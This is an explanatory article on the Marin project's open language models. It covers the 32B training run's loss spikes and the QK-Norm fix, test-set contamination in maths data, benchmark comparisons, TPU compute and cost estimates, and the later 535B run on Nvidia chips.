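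Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and didn't return to its old level. The team went back to the checkpoint from that step and rebuilt the optimizer's state so that the update limit had a proper history to compare with. This "necromancy" kept the run stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. The team then replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer. The loss looked better at first but eventually began to climb, and the team gave up on that attempt too. Marin hadn't tuned Muon for this model, so the failure is weak evidence against Muon. Together, the two attempts suggested that the fault was in the model rather than the optimizer.

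### The cure: QK-Norm

In attention, each token has a query, a list of numbers that represents what it is looking for, and a key, which represents what it offers to other tokens. To decide how much one token should draw on another, the model multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, number by number, and adds up the results:

score = (q · k) ÷ √d

Here d is the number of entries in each list. A softmax then turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The scores depend on both the direction and the length of the queries and keys, and the basic design doesn't limit the length. Suppose a token's scores for two others are 2 and 0, giving weights of 88% and 12%. If all the queries and keys become three times as long, the scores become 18 and 0, and the second weight drops to about one in 66 million. With almost all the weight on one token, training can become unstable.

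QK-Norm divides each query and key by its own length before the model compares them, so the scores can no longer grow just because the queries and keys do. Some of the benefit also comes from how the division changes the gradients. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) reports that test loss rose by 0.060 per token when training kept the division for queries but ignored its effect when calculating gradients.

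Wortsman and colleagues found that, without this normalization, the highest safe learning rate falls as models get larger. A recipe can therefore work at 8B and fail at 32B, as Marin's did. But their experiments concerned slow divergence rather than spikes, so they don't prove that attention caused Marin's trouble, and Marin's own run is stronger evidence that it did.

The team kept the parameters from step 80,000, switched to the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which is essentially Llama's with QK-Norm, and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped because the existing parameters had adapted to attention without normalization. It recovered within about 10 billion tokens (about 300 steps) by Marin's later estimate, or 6.5 billion by its earlier one. Starting again would have discarded 2.7 trillion tokens of training. The spikes did not return in the next 80,000 steps,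 far too long a period for the brief change in learning rate to explain.

The team had known about QK-Norm from the beginning and blamed its own "hubris" for leaving it out. That may be a little harsh, since Meta apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, and Marin might have managed too with other settings. But QK-Norm takes little compute and guards against instability, which helps a team that can't do many trial runs. The 535B model also has it.

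### Training on the test and scoring worse

After 160,000 steps, Marin began a cooldown called Bison, with nearly the same data mixture as the 8B model's Starling cooldown. The resulting model was generally strong, but its GSM8K score was strangely low at 54.7%, about 22 points below the worst of the models Marin compared it with. The score looked much more reasonable when the team wrote the prompts in a different style.

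The cause was contamination from the Dolmino maths data, which included a file of GSM8K test questions. Marin had updated its software to remove the file, but the training run used an older copy of the processed data that was still stored on the cluster.

Training on the test answers seems to have lowered the score, because Dolmino's copies of the questions lacked the notes that the standard test puts inside double angle brackets after each calculation. Having learned the questions without the notes, the model assigned the notes a very low probability when they appeared in the prompt. It did much better on the same questions with the notes removed. Contamination can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, so an unremarkable score doesn't prove that the data is clean. Starling used the same maths collection, so the 8B model's GSM8K result may be unreliable too.

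Marin discarded Bison, which had used about 1.1 trillion tokens, and repeated the cooldown from step 160,000. The second version, Mantis, used a better shuffle, replaced the Dolmino maths with the MegaMath collection, and later added educational Python code.

| Test | Bison | Mantis |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
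| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

Mantis improved on 13 of the 19 tests and fell on six, mostly slightly. The two maths tests and HumanEval account for about three quarters of the gain in the average. Removing the test questions can't explain all of the gain, since the new maths and code would have helped too, and Marin had no evidence that MATH was ever contaminated.

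### How Marin 32B compared

| Model | Average on 19 tests | Marin's wins, ties and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | 65.2 | |
| OLMo 2 32B | 63.2 | 14, 1, 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 65.1 | 9, 1, 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 68.1 | 8, 0, 11 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 (Nvidia) | 68.6 | 10, 0, 9 |

Marin beat OLMo 2, previously the best open-source base model, and tied with Gemma. Nvidia's Nemotron, a much smaller model, has the highest average score, although Marin beat it on 10 tests. Most of the gap between their averages comes from MATH, on which Nemotron scored 68.3% and Marin 15.3%.

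In a December 2025 post on Google's blog, the team reports a better result against Gemma, with 24 wins on 42 tests. The post doesn't name all the tests on this longer list, so readers can't check what made the difference. If the original 19 are among them, Marin won 15 of the other 23. The team notes that its model is especially good at questions that depend on knowledge, so a list with more of those would favour it.

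In the Allen Institute's *Olmo 3*, however, Marin 32B beats Gemma 3 27B on only 8 of 39 tests. It loses all 12 maths and coding tests and most of the others. The results depend on prompts and scoring as well as the choice of tests. On HumanEval, Marin beat Gemma by 42.7% to 17.6% in Marin's own testing but lost by 52.3% to 62.1% in the institute's. The institute's results aren't perfectly fair to Gemma either. It scored 12.4% on CoQA, a reading test, but 95.8% when the same test was multiple choice. Overall, the evidence puts Marin 32B ahead of OLMo 2 32B and at best level with Gemma.

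These rankings are from 2025, and some of the competing models were already old. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) had reported that the 14B Qwen3 base model was on a par with Qwen 2.5 32B. Olmo 3 32B later clearly outperformed Marin in maths and coding, though the two remained close on knowledge questions.

By October 2026, Marin's Snowball model had surpassed Marin 32B. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base version beat Marin 32B on the tests from the 32B's launch, using a tenth of the training compute and a sixteenth of the active parameters. Feuer still places the finished Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weights models of similar size.

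None of these scores measures safety. Marin's model cards for the 8B and 32B state that neither model has had any safety tuning or evaluation and that neither is meant to act fully autonomously.

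## How much computing the grants supplied, and what came after

For its first two models, Marin had to use whatever TPUs Google could lend at the time. The hardware changed once during the 8B run and twice during the 32B run.

### The machines in order

The 8B run began on two reserved v5e-256 slices, the largest TPU machine then available to Marin. Google Cloud's Multislice software let the run use both slices together. After about 2.7 trillion tokens, the TPU Research Cloud gave the project a reserved v4-2048, and Marin immediately moved the run there.

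Hall recalls that the team launched the 32B run "opportunistically", between two reservations, on four preemptible v5p-512 slices. Preemptible slices come from spare capacity, which was running short by step 18,500, so the run continued on three. A batch of 8,192 text sequences can't be divided equally among three slices, so Marin cut it to 7,680, which gave each of the remaining 768 chips ten sequences instead of eight. By step 21,010 the v5p slices were no longer reliably available, and the team moved the run to a reserved v4-2048, where it stayed.

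This last move made the run steadier but slower, because the v4-2048's peak speed is 40% lower than that of four v5p-512 slices. A v4 chip has about a third of a v5p chip's memory, so the team had to change how the program stored intermediate results. The finished model took 192,000 steps, of which 170,990 (89%) ran on reserved chips.

| Stage | Hardware | Peak speed (quadrillion FLOPs per second) | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated days |
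|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, first phase | Two v5e-256, reserved | 101 | 2.7 | 30 |
| 8B, remaining phases | v4-2048, reserved | 282 | 10.05 | 40 |
| 32B, to step 18,500 | Four v5p-512, preemptible | 470 | 0.62 | 6 |
| 32B, to step 21,010 | Three v5p-512, preemptible | 353 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 32B, to step 192,000 | v4-2048, reserved | 282 | 5.74 | 91 |
| 32B, discarded cooldown | v4-2048, reserved | 282 | 1.07 | 17 |

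### FLOPs, days and dollars

The rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token gives the compute for each finished model:

8B: 6 × 8 billion × 12.75 trillion ≈ 6.1 × 10²³ FLOPs

32B: 6 × 32 billion × 6.44 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

The 32B model has four times as many parameters as the 8B model but trained on half as many tokens, so it needed twice the compute. Its discarded cooldown took another 2.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, a third of what the whole 8B model required. Together, the two runs used about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, not counting Marin's many small experiments.

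EleutherAI trained GPT-J through the same Google programme in 2021. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and trained on about 402 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Marin 8B took about 40 times as much computing, and Marin 32B more than 80 times. A v4-2048 has about 18 times the peak speed of the v3-256 slice EleutherAI used, so the larger machine accounts for much of the increase, but Marin also had to train for longer.

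Converting FLOPs to days requires assuming an MFU. Wang's *620 Int8 Training* reports 57% for a 1.4B model that Marin trained on a v5e-256. MaxText's *Optimized models tiering* lists 65.4% for a 70B model on 512 v5p chips, using a setup Google had tuned for speed. Levanter's 2023 results were mostly around 50% for models of 13B and above. The estimates in the table assume 50%, which gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs a day on a v4-2048. Every stage would take a quarter longer at 40%, and a sixth less time at 60%.

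By this estimate, the 8B model needed about 70 days of uninterrupted training, and the 32B model needed about 115, including the discarded cooldown. The 32B figure is roughly consistent with the known dates. That run began in June 2025, and according to Google's account, Marin's model came out a month before Olmo 3 32B, which was released in November.

According to *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*, Google Cloud charged $1.20 an hour for a v5e chip and $4.20 for a v5p chip in February 2025. At full speed, a dollar would therefore buy about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on v5e or 3.9 × 10¹⁷ on v5p. At 50% MFU, the computation in the two runs would have cost about $7 million on v5e chips or $10.5 million on v5p chips.

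This is a rough guide to the grants' value, because most of the work ran on v4 chips, which are priced separately. Large customers also negotiate discounts, preemptible chips are cheaper, and lending idle hardware costs Google much less than the list price. But even half of the lower estimate would be a lot of money for a university project with one full-time employee.

### Two accounts of the 32B run

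In December 2025, Google published the Marin team's first-person account of the 32B run on its blog. The team describes the TPUs as "completely reliable for us", with predictable preemptions and nearly automatic recovery, and concludes that training a 32B model with a small team "isn't about heroics". One researcher looked after the run while working mostly on other Marin projects. Students had left for the summer, and a few doctoral students gave advice when their dissertations allowed.

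Nine months later, Hall wrote that Marin's work had until then depended on "improvisation and heroics" and that the project had hit a wall. He said one employee was not enough to look after a large run on "cobbled-together infrastructure" and preemptible chips, especially once the loss began to spike. The model "somehow limped across the finish line" after training moved back to the v4-2048.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts and differ largely in what they evaluate. Google's post is mainly about whether the chips worked and whether a run could restart after an interruption, and it is believable on both points. The loss spikes, the contaminated maths data and the poor shuffle were all faults in Marin's model, data or software that better chips would not have prevented. Kilaru and Hall had also described how Levanter used Ray, a program for coordinating work across machines, to keep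 a job going when it lost a slice.

But calling the hardware "completely reliable" leaves out that a run lasting months also needs the chips to remain available. Hall's account is more accurate on this point. The run used preemptible slices for only the first 11% of its steps, about a week's work by the estimate above. After that, it depended on a reservation from Google.

Both accounts also came from sources with something to promote. Google sells TPU time, and Hall was introducing a new run on donated Nvidia chips and thanking the organisation that now employed him. But he mostly criticises Marin's own arrangements, for which he was largely responsible, and this makes his criticism more credible.

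### From one employee to ten

At Open Athena, Marin's staff could specialise. For the 535B model, Larry Dial led the design and training recipe, Will Held prepared much of the data and the tests, and Isaac Hodes worked out which questions the team had to answer before launch. Hall missed the final preparations because he was on holiday in Costa Rica when the chips arrived several weeks early, and was then ill with chikungunya for weeks. The launch went ahead without him, which would have been impossible a year before.

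The team also replaced some of the improvised infrastructure. It built Iris, a scheduler that assigns jobs to computers anywhere in the world the project has access to them, and DataKit, a system for selecting and mixing training text. In September 2026 Hall reported that the 535B run recovered from hardware failures automatically, and the staff on call had no pager system.

Marin had welcomed outside contributions from the start, but Feuer writes that the October 2026 release of Snowball was the first to include substantial work by researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. They came from Berkeley and the Jülich research centre in Germany. Until then, Marin's openness had mainly meant that outsiders could watch and comment.

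Before it changed hardware, the larger team trained three notable sets of models on TPUs:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute of the largest run (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, a series of models for studying scale | Up to 25B | Up to 600 billion | About 1 × 10²³ |
| 129B mixture of experts | 129B, 16B active | 1 trillion | About 1 × 10²³ |
| Snowball, a mixture of experts | 67B, 2B active | 10 trillion | About 1.2 × 10²³ |

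None of these runs used more than about a tenth of the 32B model's compute, so Marin's progress in this period came from better methods and more staff rather than larger individual runs.

The hardware still limited what the methods could achieve. Hall reports that the 129B model's recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory, but only 3.6 times as fast in practice on v4 chips. Feuer says the team also compromised on Snowball's design to suit its TPUs.

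It is unclear whether the TPU Research Cloud supplied the chips for these later models. Open Athena credits the programme by name for the 8B and 32B models, but for Snowball it mentions only "v4 TPUs". Hall also names the chip used for the 129B model but not who supplied it. The programme had already lent Marin v4 chips, so a continued grant is plausible, but a rental or a separate agreement with Google would fit the evidence just as well.

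### Predicting the loss before a run

Marin now publishes a forecast of the loss before it starts a large run, a practice called preregistration. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to existing results, because readers can see whether the forecast was wrong.

The forecast comes from training many smaller models. For each of several compute budgets, the team tries different ways of dividing the budget between parameters and tokens. One of the Delphi models, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on only 7 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A model with 1.7 billion parameters could train on about 29 billion tokens for the same budget. The best result at each budget gives one point on a curve, which researchers often write in this form:

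loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove. The small runs determine E, A and α, and the formula then gives the predicted loss at a much larger C. Suppose E is 1.5, and the rest of the loss is 1.0 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and shrinks by a fifth whenever compute grows tenfold. The total loss would be 2.50 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 2.30 at 10²¹, 2.14 at 10²² and 2.01 at 10²³.

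According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the preregistered forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 0.2% of the final loss and was based on runs that used 300 times less compute than the model. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the forecast loss for the 129B model was 2.252. Hall gives the error as less than 1%, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.27. According to a one-line summary on the site that reposted Liang's message, the model did better than forecast. Dial writes that Snowball also came within 1% of its forecast and that neither mixture-of-experts model had any loss spikes.

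Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 1% error in forecasting it corresponds to a large difference in compute. On the invented curve above, lowering the loss by 1% at 10²³ FLOPs would take about 50% more compute, while lowering it by 0.2% would take about 8% more. The real curves have different numbers but a similar shape. By this measure, Delphi's forecast was very precise. The forecasts for the other two models were good enough to reveal a badly broken run, but a fairly large drop in efficiency could have gone unnoticed.

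### Twice the compute on Nvidia chips

The foundation of Lori Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, paid for the computing behind the 535B model. Marin received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at the cloud company CoreWeave on 15 July 2026. Hall says the grant made the jump in scale possible. He doesn't blame TPUs for the move to GPUs, which required the team to adapt all its training software and infrastructure.

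The run probably used 704 of the 768 chips. The chips sit in racks of 72, but Wojdyla explains that a rack counts as healthy with 64 working, so 768 chips make 12 racks. In his example, each rack handles 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, or about 4.2 million tokens. Dial gives 46.1 million tokens per step for the whole run, which implies 11 racks. Huxiu also reported 11. The twelfth rack may have been a spare.

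The finished model has nearly 17 times as many parameters as Marin 32B, but it uses only 23 billion of them for each token:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

This is only about twice the compute of the 32B model. Each token took less arithmetic than in the 32B model, so the increase came from training on 2.8 times as many tokens. The two earlier runs on Google's TPUs, including the discarded cooldown, together used more than four fifths as much compute as this one.

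The larger difference was speed. The 535B model trained for about 80 days, so it averaged around 2.6 times the useful speed of a v4-2048 at 50% MFU. If a v4-2048 lost as much efficiency on this model as on the 129B one, training would have taken more than a year. Marin could not have finished the run by December on the v4-2048, which had trained most of the 32B model.

To meet the deadline, Dial planned about 25 days to prepare the hardware and software, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Every week, the team considered whether to start training or keep making the program faster. Another week of preparation would use up almost 9% of the training time, so it was worthwhile only if it made the program nearly 10% faster. Marin also planned for serious delays. If a problem arose in the first quarter of the run, the team could reduce the total number of tokens and adjust the learning rate and data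 to match.

To forecast the loss, the team first trained four smaller mixtures of experts, the largest with 27.7 billion parameters. According to Huxiu, these took about 1% of the final run's compute. In some of the small models, the gradients grew during the first 40% of training and then shrank as the learning rate fell, so similar growth in the large model would not by itself be a reason to stop. But the large model has 19 times as many parameters as the largest trial model, and some problems with communication between chips may appear only at full size.

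The published forecast was for the loss on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. Hall wrote on 3 September, about two weeks after the launch, that the run was matching the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced.

That early match is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecast was for the finished model. During the run, the team changed the data mixture, the length of the text sequences and the method of sending tokens between chips. Open Athena had expected such improvements and called its forecast a lower bound on the model's performance. A final result better than the forecast could mean that the changes helped, that the forecast was too cautious, or both.
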